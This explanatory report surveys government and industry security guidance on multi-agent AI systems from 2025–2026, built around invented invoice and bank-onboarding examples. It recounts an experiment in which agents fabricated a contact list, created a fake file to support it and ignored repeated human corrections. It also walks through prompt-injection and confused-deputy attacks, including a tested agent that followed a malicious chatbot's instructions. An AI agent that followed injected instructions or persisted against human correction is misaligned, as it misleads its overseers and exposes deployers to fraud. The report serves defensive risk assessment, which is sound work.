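# National cybersecurity agency guidance on multi-agent AI systems since 2025

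## Multi-agent systems and the bodies that publish guidance on them

An AI agent is a system built around an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, with limited human direction. For example, a system that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and issues the refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only drafts a reply is not. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that delegate tasks, exchange messages or depend on each other's output. Since 2025, several governments have published security guidance for agents. Some of it covers how agents should identify each other, how far they should rely on what other agents send them, and which human is accountable for the result.

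The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, says in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that there is no consensus on what counts as an agent. It instead lists features that agents commonly share: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand use a similar description in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which they published together on 1 May 2026. This report calls that document the "Five Eyes guidance", after the usual name for the group of countries. The six agencies add that some systems create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, in ways that operators cannot always see. The number of agents in a system can therefore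 change while it runs.

### Three agents and an invoice

A company might use three AI agents to pay its suppliers. An office manager asks the system to pay the invoices due this week. The orchestrator, the agent that divides a task among other agents, splits this request into two jobs. A retrieval agent searches the company's mailbox and supplier records and returns a name, an amount and an account number for each invoice. A payments agent, the only one with access to the company's bank account, then sends the money.

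The company divides the work among several agents partly as a security measure. The retrieval agent reads strangers' emails but cannot spend money, and the payments agent never opens an email. IMDA gives the same reason for dividing work among agents, since the company can then set each one's tools and permissions separately. It also describes three common arrangements, adapted from material by Amazon Web Services. In a sequential arrangement, each agent's output becomes the next agent's input. In a supervisor arrangement, like the one here, a single agent calls on specialists. In a swarm, the agents work at the same time and hand off to one another as needed.

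When the orchestrator delegates a task, it also passes on the authority to do it. The delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which both pass, here from the manager to the orchestrator to the payments agent. Suppose the manager may approve payments of up to $5,000. That limit protects the company only if it is passed down the chain with the task, or if someone has built it into the payments agent.

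Two open protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), introduced by Anthropic, connects agents to tools and data. The retrieval agent might use it to reach the mailbox, and the payments agent to reach the bank. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and exchange tasks, so the orchestrator could use it to query a supplier's billing agent. Both protocols standardise how agents send requests, but the company still has to work out whether the receiver should act on them.

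Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, with no reliable boundary between them. A fraudster could email an invoice containing an instruction in tiny print to mark it as already approved, and the retrieval agent might comply.

A trusted agent with high privileges becomes a confused deputy when someone without those privileges gets it to act on their behalf. The payments agent is the obvious candidate, because anyone who can shape its requests can in effect use the bank account. The Five Eyes guidance describes a similar scenario, in which an attacker takes over a low-risk tool in a procurement agent's workflow, then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look normal because the actions came from the agent authorized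 to take them.

Mutual TLS is an encrypted connection in which each side proves its identity with a certificate. On an ordinary secure website, only the site does this. Mutual TLS lets the payments agent reject connections from anything impersonating the orchestrator, but it doesn't check whether the real orchestrator's request makes sense.

### Why securing each agent does not secure the system

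Suppose the company tests its three agents one at a time and all three pass. The retrieval agent reports accurately what the documents contain. The orchestrator gives each job to the right agent. The payments agent accepts requests only from the orchestrator, over mutual TLS, and pays the exact amount requested to the account requested. Then a fraudster emails a convincing invoice in a real supplier's name, with a new account number and no hidden instructions. The retrieval agent reports the number accurately, the orchestrator passes it on and the payments agent pays the fraudster, so the company loses the money even though each agent behaved as it had in testing.

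A careful payments agent would have compared the account number with the supplier records, so one can argue that this agent was never secure in the first place. But the repair takes more than a change to one agent. The payments agent needs access to the supplier records and a rule for what to do when the records and the request disagree. The company also has to decide who may edit the records. If the retrieval agent can edit them, the check offers little protection, because that agent reads email from strangers. These decisions concern how the agents fit together, and testing one agent alone would not reveal the need for them.

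The Australian government commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) from the research organisation Gradient Institute. The report starts from the claim that individually safe and reliable agents do not necessarily make a safe and reliable system. IMDA's reason is that agents do not always respond the same way, so possible outcomes multiply as they interact, and testing each agent separately will miss some behaviour.

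Whether multi-agent systems bring qualitatively different risks is still under study, according to IMDA. In its summary of the Gradient Institute report, the Australian government says that none of the failure modes is entirely new, but under a later heading it says that multi-agent systems pose an entirely new set of risks. The first claim is easier to defend, because people forged invoices and spread office rumours before there were computers. According to the same summary, agents change the speed and scale of the failure and the number of chances a person has to catch it.

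If *n* agents can all communicate directly with each other, they have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise channels. Ten agents have 45 channels, or 9 if all traffic passes through one of them acting as orchestrator. Twenty agents have 190, or 19 with an orchestrator. Each channel needs authentication, logging and a rule about what the receiver will accept, so the arrangement greatly affects how much work it takes to secure the system.

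However, an attacker who takes over the orchestrator has a channel to all nine of the other agents. A small number of channels also does not stop bad content from spreading, since the forged account number crossed only two. The count also leaves out indirect routes, because agents that share a folder or a memory store can influence each other without exchanging messages.

In one of the few real cases in the government documents, agents accepted another agent's false output with no attacker involved. Gradient Institute recounts a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent made up a contact list and asked a second agent to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts, which made the invented list look real. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and had recently become corrupted, and they all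 dropped their work to recover it, even though humans repeatedly told them that there had never been a list. This single anecdote doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it does show that they can persist after humans correct the agents.

Authority can also pass along a chain of agents unchecked. In the invoice example, the manager with the $5,000 limit forwards a bill for $40,000. The orchestrator sends a payment request that omits who made it. The payments agent verifies that the request came from the orchestrator and pays. The limit would have stopped a single agent with the manager's permissions. The Five Eyes guidance covers a related problem, in which a system checks permissions once at start-up and keeps relying on the result after circumstances have changed.

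The remaining case is a compromised peer that the others trust. Suppose a prompt injection has compromised the retrieval agent. Its certificate is still valid, so mutual TLS lets its messages through, and the other agents have no reason to handle its account numbers differently than before. This is worse than an accidental error because an attacker can adjust the false output until it passes whatever checks exist. The six agencies say more generally that if agent A fully trusts agent B, a compromise of B can spread to A and to agents beyond it. Their scenarios are invented, like most in government guidance, and explain how an attack could proceed but not how likely it is.

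### Who publishes the guidance, and what they can demand

A company paying an invoice cannot inspect its supplier's billing agent, log its activity or switch it off. Someone else would have to set the rules for both sides. The bodies that have written about agents since 2025 differ widely in their ability to do so.

Cybersecurity agencies are government bodies that defend networks and advise others on how to do so. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA Singapore here, because the Cloud Security Alliance is also abbreviated CSA) published the final version of *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum to its earlier guidelines on AI systems, on 17 June 2026. It also wrote *Securing Agentic AI: A Discussion Paper*, on open problems, with the research organisation FAR.AI. France's ANSSI and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) jointly produced *Design Principles for LLM-based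 Systems with Zero Trust* (2026). Zero trust means that no component accepts a request merely because it comes from inside the network. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies that wrote the Five Eyes guidance, published its own advice as a blog post on 20 August 2026. Formal guidance will eventually replace the post, according to Mascellino (2026) in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

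Some of these agencies have legal powers. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue directives that bind civilian federal agencies, and Singapore's cybersecurity law allows codes of practice that bind the owners of critical infrastructure. Neither country has used those powers for the guidance discussed here. The Five Eyes guidance ends with a disclaimer that describes the material as general in nature and excludes liability for losses from relying on it.

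Other government departments approach the subject from the perspective of business and innovation. IMDA regulates telecoms and media companies, but its framework for agents is a best-practice guide, as the law firm CMS describes it in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. The Australian report is also non-binding and even less prescriptive. It aims to map risks and controls and identify who could act on each.

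Standards institutes write the catalogues that others later make compulsory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains one called SP 800-53, a long list of controls, meaning specific technical or organisational measures that reduce a security risk. Private companies may ignore it. US federal agencies have to draw on it for most of their systems. NIST is now preparing "overlays" for AI, which NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines as fully specified sets of controls, tailored from the catalogue's baselines. An overlay for multi-agent systems would probably have the most direct route from advice to obligation of anything in this field. It does not exist yet. On NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project's web page, it was still a proposed use case in October 2026. (The odd title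 follows an executive order of September 2026 that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Older NIST documents keep the old name.)

Industry groups have no legal power, but they published guidance early. OWASP, a non-profit foundation best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, released its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* in April 2025, before any of the government documents in the table below. Threat modelling means working out in advance how an attacker could get in and what they could reach. The Cloud Security Alliance also has a threat-modelling framework for agents, called MAESTRO. Both IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies refer readers to OWASP for lists of threats.

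Vendors sell or give away the models, protocols and platforms. They cannot fine anyone, but they may have the most immediate influence because they choose the default settings, which many customers never change. They also have a commercial interest in recommending controls that they sell.

All the documents in the table are voluntary for private companies, including the most recent, a set of ten practices from NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency (NSA) for responding to incidents in which agents go wrong. Townsend (2026) reported it on 20 October in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. A private contract can still make voluntary guidance binding. For example, a bank can bind a supplier to the Five Eyes guidance by writing it into the supplier's contract, provided the wording is exact enough for someone to check compliance.

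| First published | Latest version or update | Publisher | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | – | OWASP | Multi-agent threat modelling guide | Industry guide |
| 14 August 2025 | Project page updated 20 October 2026 | NIST | Concept paper on control overlays for AI | Proposal |
| 2025 | On ANSSI's site since 12 May 2026 | ANSSI and BSI | Zero-trust design principles | Joint recommendations |
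| 22 October 2025 (draft) | 17 June 2026 (final) | Cyber Security Agency of Singapore | Addendum on securing agentic AI | Agency guidance |
| 22 January 2026 | Version 1.5, 20 May 2026 (updated 5 June) | IMDA | Governance framework for agentic AI | Best-practice guide |
| 1 May 2026 | – | Six agencies of five countries | Five Eyes guidance | Joint agency guidance |
| 10 August 2026 | – | Gradient Institute, for the Australian government | Report on multi-agent risks and controls | Commissioned analysis |
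| 20 August 2026 | – | UK NCSC | Advice on agentic AI | Interim blog post |
| October 2026 | – | NIST, CISA and NSA | Ten incident-response practices | Voluntary practices |

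## Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on assessing risk across a chain of agents

CSA Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* ("the Addendum") builds on two documents the agency published in October 2024. The Guidelines set out security principles for AI systems in general, and the Companion Guide suggests practical measures for following them. The Addendum adds a way to assess the risks of a particular agentic system and a set of controls to choose from after the assessment.

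Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of cybersecurity, announced the draft at Singapore International Cyber Week on 22 October 2025, according to a press release from CSA Singapore (2025). The consultation ran until 31 December, and the final version followed on 17 June 2026. The agency's web page for the final version describes it in almost the same words as the October press release used for the draft, with the same two aims and the same three example uses (coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection). The page does not list the changes from the draft.

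The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its discussion paper with FAR.AI two days after the draft. According to the agency's summary, conventional security controls are necessary but not sufficient for agents, and several important problems remain open. The agency expects that turning high-level ideas into practical safeguards will take coordinated technical, operational and policy work. Companies following the Addendum will therefore be assessing systems that, by the agency's account, nobody yet fully knows how to secure.

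### What businesses asked for

The American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, which represents nearly 650 companies, replied the day before the deadline. Its *Response to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) Public Consultation* (2025) welcomes the agency's confirmation that the Addendum is an informational supplement and not mandatory, and praises the workflow maps and case studies.

AmChamSG's main questions were about taint tracing, or following untrusted data through a workflow to see which later steps it can influence. It asked how a company should find tainted flows without building expensive new systems, how to keep tracing them over the life of the system, and how much priority tracing should have relative to other controls. It also asked for help defining trust and criticality, since both vary with a company's size and industry. To avoid overly prescriptive rules, it suggested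 that companies classify their data or use an existing trust framework to decide what to trust.

AmChamSG also asked how a company can tell whether human oversight is "adequate", as the draft advises, when a decision is irreversible, and how people can oversee agents that make decisions faster than a person can read. Its more routine requests included a reference to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and alignment with existing cybersecurity certifications.

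The security vendor CrowdStrike (2025) pointed out that taint tracing and continuous monitoring both depend on telemetry, the records that systems produce about their own activity. A company that keeps its login records in one product and its cloud records in another will struggle to follow a piece of data from one agent to the next. CrowdStrike asked the agency to recognise that "unified data layers", which bring such records together, make agents easier to secure. It sells such products, so the request is self-interested, but the point is sound because nobody can trace a hand-off that no system recorded.

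### What the assessment looks at

The Addendum compares single-agent with multi-agent systems, and one risk it associates with multi-agent systems is correlated failure, in which several agents fail together for the same reason. This matters most when one agent is supposed to check another. Suppose two agents each miss 5% of forged documents. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same forgery 0.25% of the time. If they run on the same model and the same forgeries fool them, both miss it 5% of the time, because the second agent catches nothing that the first missed.

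In most real pairs of checkers, the misses are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. If both checkers have the same miss rate *p* and their misses have a correlation *ρ*, the chance that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With a 5% miss rate and a correlation of 0.5, that chance is about 2.6%, roughly ten times what it would be if the misses were independent. A company that assumes independence because its diagram shows two separate checkers will badly overrate the second check.

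The assessor then looks at how the agents connect. The Addendum has six design patterns, ranging from a sequence to a swarm. In a sequence, data can travel only forwards, so a compromised agent cannot affect earlier ones unless they share memory or files. In a swarm, the assessor cannot assume that any agent is safe from a compromised one.

The Addendum classifies autonomy using a scale from the chipmaker NVIDIA. At level 0, one request produces one call to a model. At level 1, a request triggers several calls in an order that a programmer has fixed. At level 2, the model chooses between routes, but only at fixed points. At level 3, the model chooses freely which tools or other models to call, revises its own plan and decides when it has finished. The scale measures how predictable the workflow is, not how dangerous it is, so a level 1 system that pays invoices can lose more money than a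 level 3 system that searches a library catalogue.

That is one reason to look at capabilities as well. The capabilities covered in the Addendum include "agent delegation", the ability to assign work to other agents. In its response, CrowdStrike says that internet access, business transactions, system management and multi-agent systems in general call for more care. Capabilities are often riskier in combination than separately. In the invoice example, giving email access and spending power to different agents protects the company much less if the retrieval agent can delegate to the payments agent.

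### Tracing a client through onboarding

The example below applies the Addendum's method to client onboarding, in which a bank checks a new customer and opens an account. The steps are to map the workflow, find where an attacker could get in, score the risk, choose controls and score the risk again. The bank, its agents and the scores are invented.

A small company applies for an account by uploading its documents. Five agents handle the application in turn.

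| Agent | What it reads | What it passes on | How the applicant can influence the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Uploaded documents | Registration number, directors' names, description of the business | Directly, by writing the documents |
| Registry | The official company register | The company's registered details | By choosing which registration number to supply |
| Screening | Sanctions lists and news sites | A report on each director | By publishing favourable web pages |
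| Risk | The three outputs above | A summary and a risk rating | Through any of the three |
| Account | The risk rating | An open account, or a referral to staff | Through the rating |

The bank first identifies the two sources of untrusted data, the uploaded documents and the open web. It then identifies the harmful action, opening an account for a criminal, and checks whether any route connects the sources to that action. One route runs from the documents through the intake and risk agents to the account agent. Another runs from the web through the screening and risk agents to the account agent.

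It is easy to overlook that the registry agent can pass on taint even when its output is true. The register is reliable and the agent may report it perfectly, but the applicant chose the number that the agent looked up, and could have supplied the number of a respectable company that has nothing to do with the application.

An attacker using the first route might add a sentence to the business description saying that the bank's compliance team has already cleared the directors and rated them low-risk. The intake agent copies the description faithfully and passes it to the risk agent, which treats the sentence as a fact about the bank's process or as an instruction, and gives a low rating. The account agent then opens the account. As with the forged invoice, checking the agents' identities would not have prevented this.

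The Addendum scores a risk by multiplying its impact by its likelihood. On five-point scales, the bank might give this route 16 out of 25, with 4 for impact because money laundering could follow and 4 for likelihood because anyone can upload a document.

The bank then chooses three controls. The intake agent stops passing on free text and returns only a registration number, names and an industry code from a fixed list. Ordinary software, not a model, compares the names with the register and works out the rating. New accounts cannot send money abroad until an employee has reviewed the file. The first two controls make the attack less likely to succeed, so likelihood falls to 2. The third limits what a successful attacker can do, so impact falls to 3 and the new score is 6.

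The first control removes the attacker's instructions but not false information, since a false industry code fits the required format as well as a true one. On the second route, a planted web page can still cause the wrong answer even if the bank reduces the screening report to "match" or "no match". The bank should therefore not treat a value as clean just because it passes a format check. It needs a second source that the applicant does not control, and for some facts there may be none.

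The scores are only ranks, so a fall from 16 to 6 does not mean the bank has removed five-eighths of the risk. A disaster that almost never happens (5 × 1) gets the same score as a nuisance that happens daily (1 × 5). Two careful assessors could easily disagree about whether the new likelihood is 2 or 3, which would move the result from 6 to 9. The map of the workflow is probably more useful than the score, because someone else can check whether a route on it exists.

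### Loops, memory and bought-in services

The bank's workflow runs in one direction, so its routes are easy to list. Ten yes-or-no decision points in a level 2 system can give up to 1,024 routes, which a computer can easily list, though doing so by hand would be tedious. At level 3 the number of routes is unlimited, because nothing forces the agents to stop handing work to each other. If four agents can each hand work to any of the other three, there are 59,049 possible sequences for the first ten hand-offs alone.

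Yet the Addendum urges taint tracing most strongly for levels 2 and 3. Tracing is still workable there because an assessor does not need to list every route. The assessor can mark the agents that read untrusted data, then mark every agent that accepts anything from a marked one, and repeat until no new marks appear. With a fixed set of agents, this always finishes, however many loops the workflow has.

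The assessor loses precision when every agent in a loop can eventually send something to every other, because a single untrusted email then taints them all. That result is correct but nearly useless for deciding which agent to worry about. The company can still use it to decide where to put checks. Since the company cannot keep the taint away from the agents, it should guard the tools that can do damage, such as the one that opens accounts. This assumes that the company knows which agents and tools exist. A system that creates sub-agents or finds new partners while it runs can add routes after the assessment.

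A company can recover some precision by tracing data at run time. Each message carries a label that records where its contents came from, and a sensitive tool rejects any request with the wrong label. An application that involved no web search would then not be marked as tainted by the web, even though the workflow allows such a search. CrowdStrike's point about telemetry applies here, because a label gives no protection if one product writes it and the next drops it.

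Language models make the labels hard to manage. When a model reads ten documents and writes a paragraph, there is no reliable way to tell which of the ten shaped it, so the cautious choice is to give the paragraph all ten labels. If the agents share a memory, they then read that paragraph in later tasks and spread its labels further. After a few weeks, most of the memory may carry a warning, including parts that no attacker influenced. Someone has to decide which checks are good enough to remove a label, which is close to AmChamSG's request that trust be defined for each company.

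If a bank sent every tainted action to a person, 400 applications a day at two minutes each would require more than 13 hours of review, and two minutes is not long to detect a good forgery. OWASP lists overwhelming human reviewers as a separate threat, and the draft Addendum includes it too. If nearly everything carries a warning, reviewers will learn to click through. The bank would do better to save their time for the few actions it cannot reverse, but it would still need a good answer to AmChamSG's question about what counts as adequate oversight of those actions.

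Many companies will buy some of their agents as a service and won't be able to see how they work. Suppose the bank buys its screening from a supplier. The bank can draw the service as one box and treat all of its output as tainted if any of its input was. It should also assume that the service reads the open web, unless the supplier shows otherwise. These assumptions help the bank avoid missing tainted data without knowing how the service is designed, but they cause more false alarms.

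The box on the map cannot show whether the supplier runs the same model as the bank's own risk agent, in which case the two may fail together, or whether it keeps a memory that other customers' data can reach. Only the vendors and developers of a bought-in service can fill in these details, so the bank has to ask them. AmChamSG proposed that companies use the draft's supply chain policy to identify agentic workflows, and a purchasing contract is a natural place to require this information. The discussion paper counts vendors and developers among those who share responsibility for securing agents.

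## Singapore's IMDA framework for agentic AI

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* covers every organisation that deploys agents, whether it builds or buys them. Under the framework, a bank that buys a screening agent from a supplier is still responsible for what the agent does. Josephine Teo launched the framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, and the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as the first of its kind. Compliance is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions.

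The framework has four parts. The first covers assessing the risks and limiting what an organisation's agents can do, and the second covers making humans accountable for those agents. The third covers technical controls, testing and monitoring, and the fourth covers what users need to know. Advice on systems with several agents is spread across the first three.

### What the May revision added

In version 1.0, IMDA gave two short examples of risks from agents working together. In one, an agent invents an inventory figure and other agents order stock based on it. In the other, agents that manage a factory's machines and supplies interact unpredictably and cause a bottleneck. Version 1.5, which followed feedback from more than 60 companies, has a separate passage on multi-agent risks. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026),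 it also has new case studies on subjects including multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

Several of the added risks can arise without an attacker. A customer support agent may offer refunds to close complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks them. Taint tracing would not reveal this conflict, because both agents could be working from trustworthy data. Two agents on the same task may interpret the user's request differently and work towards different goals. Pricing agents at competing companies may settle on higher prices without being instructed to collude. Researchers have already studied this in simpler pricing algorithms. IMDA also warns of "agent sprawl", where a company deploys so many agents that nobody keeps track of them all.

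IMDA's list of multi-agent risks cites an earlier paper by Gradient Institute, which later wrote the Australian government's report. Points on which the Singaporean and Australian documents agree are therefore not independent findings.

### Identity and delegated authority

IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically, and that a central system issue and track these identities. It also recommends that the organisation record whether an agent is acting independently or for a particular person. The $40,000 payment in the earlier example went through partly because the orchestrator's request omitted the manager's name.

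Each agent's identity should be traceable to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. If the orchestrator supervises the payments agent, the company still has to record who supervises the orchestrator, so that the record doesn't end at a piece of software.

The framework's main rule on authority is that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. For example, a manager with a $5,000 payment limit could not use an agent to obtain a $40,000 payment. Permissions should also be narrow, expire after a set time or at the end of a session, and be non-transferable by default.

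That last condition is hard for an orchestrator to meet, because its job is to pass work to other agents. The central system could give the payments agent a new permission for each task, such as paying one $4,200 invoice within the next hour, so that the orchestrator never passes on its own authority. IMDA does not specify a mechanism, and it acknowledges that current identity systems work poorly when agents create sub-agents or act for several people with different permissions. For example, if the payments agent also serves a director with a $50,000 limit, it must be able to spend that much, and only a check on each request stops the manager from using the director's limit.

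A case study from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, describes one such check. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the expense rules and the maximum bank transfer. Separate secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it does not allow. The agent never receives salaries or bank account numbers. This system has only one agent, but the same check would work on the payments agent because the check does not rely on the orchestrator being honest or correct.

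### Dividing responsibility

IMDA describes a chain of six parties: model developers, platform providers, tool providers, system providers, deployers and end users. One organisation can have several of these roles. The deployer remains responsible for the deployment and should use contracts to set outside parties' obligations to it on matters such as security and performance. It should also ask suppliers for technical features such as separate identity tokens for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a supplier cannot provide them, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

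The table applies this chain to the invoice system, assuming the company bought most of it. The questions in the last column are illustrations, since the framework does not go into this much detail.

| Party | Role in the invoice system | What the company should settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplies the language model behind the agents | Will it give notice before changing the model? |
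| Platform provider | Hosts the agents | Do the logs show which agent called which? |
| Tool provider | Runs the connection to the bank | Can the tool itself enforce a payment limit? |
| System provider | Assembled the three agents | Did it test them together? |
| Deployer | The company | Who inside the company is accountable for the system? |
| End user | The office manager | Which payments must the manager check? |

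IMDA suggests that deployers divide duties internally among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. PwC Singapore did something similar with a system of three agents that draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, the development team builds and monitors the system, and subject experts review each draft. PwC divided these duties by function instead of giving each agent an owner, which seems sensible because a fault that arises between two agents could otherwise leave their owners blaming each other. PwC also has an easier problem than the company with the invoices, because an expert can correct a bad draft before anyone relies on it.

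### After a wrong payment

Suppose the company paid $4,200 to the fraudster on the forged invoice. Under the framework, the company is accountable as deployer. Its senior managers are responsible for the decision to let agents make payments, and the product team is responsible for a design that let an unchecked account number reach the bank. The cybersecurity team should have considered forged invoices when it modelled the threats. The office manager's responsibility depends on what the company had asked the manager to check. If a supplier built the system, the company may be able to recover the money under its contract, but the framework does not determine who bears the loss.

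Several limits could have prevented the payment. IMDA advises against letting agents edit sensitive databases unless strictly necessary, so the retrieval agent should have had read-only access to the supplier records. IMDA also prefers limits enforced by ordinary software to instructions in a prompt, which a model may fail to follow. The bank connection could therefore have blocked payments to any account not already in those records.

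Only two of the framework's sample controls are specifically for interactions between agents. Agents should exchange structured messages instead of free text, and they should have limited access to shared memory. As in the bank example, structured messages would remove hidden instructions but not a forged account number. It would be safer for the orchestrator to send a supplier's reference number instead of an account number, and for the payments tool to look up the account.

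IMDA lists making payments as an example of an irreversible action that may need human approval. It also describes a looser arrangement in which a person approves only payments above a set amount. With a $5,000 threshold, this payment would have gone through without approval. The company would have done better to require approval whenever a supplier's account number changes, which fits IMDA's advice to have people review unusual behaviour. The approval request would have to show the old and new numbers, and the reviewer should phone the supplier using contact details from the old records. If no reviewer is available, the payment should wait, because IMDA recommends denying actions by default when the approval process fails.

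IMDA also partly answers the question AmChamSG raised about adequate oversight. Organisations can track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to decide. If a manager approves 300 payments in a row at four seconds each, the speed suggests that the manager isn't checking them properly. The absence of rejections is harder to interpret, because all 300 payments may have been correct. The company could add a few fake invoices to the queue to test whether the manager catches them.

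### Testing agents together

IMDA recommends testing agents individually and then as a system, including how the other agents behave when an attacker has compromised one. For the invoice system, a tester could make the retrieval agent return false account numbers and see whether any payment goes through. Since agents vary from run to run, the tester should repeat each test. IMDA does not say how many times, but a fault that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs, and it takes about 300 runs to bring that chance down to 5%.

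The number of test runs grows quickly in larger systems. Stability Solutions, a company that provides infrastructure for verifying data, runs 26 agents across almost all of its functions. They form 325 pairs, so testing one scenario 300 times for each pair would take 97,500 runs and still not cover any failure that involves three agents. A company like this would have to concentrate its testing on the agents that can do the most damage.

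Two of the published tests concern how agents handle other systems and other people's permissions. The AI consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an internal system at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, in which an orchestration layer handles multi-step tasks. Its testers logged in with seven accounts that had different permissions and asked increasingly indirect questions about information those accounts could not access, such as a hotel's quarterly revenue. In a similar test of the invoice system, testers would log in as the manager and try to get the $40,000 bill paid.

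In the other test, Google and several Singapore government bodies, including IMDA, examined an agent that evaluates third-party chatbots. The testers built a malicious chatbot that put instructions in its replies, and in some cases the agent followed them and opened arbitrary web addresses. This is better evidence than the invented scenarios in most government guidance, though the framework does not report how often the agent followed the instructions.

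IMDA also recommends releasing agents gradually and logging the messages between them, because some failures appear only after agents have worked together for a while. Alerts can come from simple thresholds, statistical checks or other agents that act as monitors. If a monitor runs on the same model as the agents it watches, they may all fail in the same way. Changes to one agent can affect others, so a new model or tool should trigger a review.

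IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* had left agentic AI for future work, but on 14 October 2026, after publishing the framework, IMDA launched a second kit for testing agents. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) describes its four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. According to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (2026), testers look at the tools an agent used, the information it accessed and whether it respected its permissions. All three agents in the invoice system could pass these checks if the tester did not also follow the account number from one agent's log to the next. In *Opening keynote by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo said more generally that tests must account for multiple agents and the orchestration between them.

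Companies can also hire an outside tester. The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, has accredited its first five testing firms for one year each. AsiaOne reports that the accreditation covers specific skills and not every type of AI system. A company with several agents should therefore ask whether a firm's accreditation covers testing them together.

### How it fits with the Addendum

IMDA's framework helps an organisation decide whether to use agents for a task and who will be accountable for them. CSA Singapore's Addendum helps the organisation find the routes an attacker could take and choose controls to block them. The two documents fit together fairly well, since both assess risk by likelihood and impact, and IMDA refers readers to the Addendum for threat modelling, taint tracing and a longer list of controls. However, version 1.5 of the framework cites the October 2025 draft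 of the Addendum, because the framework was last updated 12 days before CSA Singapore published the final text.

In the refund dispute, a manager has to decide which policy takes priority, and that decision then has to go into both agents' rules. Tracing untrusted data would not resolve a conflict between agents with different goals, and neither would IMDA's two sample controls.

Connections to other organisations' agents are a larger gap. IMDA notes that a company may be unable to inspect an external system well enough to predict its behaviour. For this reason, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents in purchased software to that software by default. Stability Solutions gave its public-facing agent, Howard, a separate memory, and employees vet outsiders' messages before Howard receives them. However, the company's internal agents choose what goes into that memory, so the separation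 depends on their judgement about what is confidential. Stability expects to stop vetting messages as Howard improves. Neither case study includes figures on failures, so it is hard to tell how well these measures work.

In Parliament on 4 November 2026, MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a more ambitious solution, a national registry where anyone could check an agent's identity and authority. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) reports that the government supports the aims but has not committed to a registry. IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and others whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is working with financial institutions and AI firms on a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a transaction goes through.

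A registry could let the company confirm that a billing agent belongs to its supplier, but it would not have stopped the forged invoice, which arrived by ordinary email. The government is studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026), so stricter rules may come first for those uses.

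## The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026

IMDA leaves each organisation to decide which tasks suit an agent. In the Five Eyes guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and five partner agencies instead advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since an organisation may be able to shorten the task or drop it.

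ASD's cyber security centre wrote the document with CISA and the NSA from the United States, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and the national cyber security centres of New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is intended for governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. The agencies organised the recommendations by stage, from design to operation, and identified which of developers, vendors and operators each part is mainly for. They suggest that buyers also read the parts meant for developers when choosing a product. For example, a company buying an invoice system could turn the design advice into questions for its supplier.

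### What counts as low-risk

The agencies tell organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to stop agents approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier activities. They do not define "low-risk". The company with the three invoice agents would struggle to justify its payments agent under these criteria, because a bank transfer to a fraudster is hard to reverse. It could still let agents read invoices, match them with orders and prepare the payments, as long as an employee sends the money.

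Other parts of the document fit its central advice poorly. The agencies say in their introduction that agents already support mission-critical work in infrastructure and defence, and they later set approval rules for "high stakes" actions. An organisation that followed the central advice would have few such actions to approve. The agencies probably expect many readers to use agents for riskier work than they recommend, and want those readers to have the controls anyway. But they list more than 100 recommended practices without marking any that a low-risk system, such as an agent that sorts a shop's newsletters, can skip.

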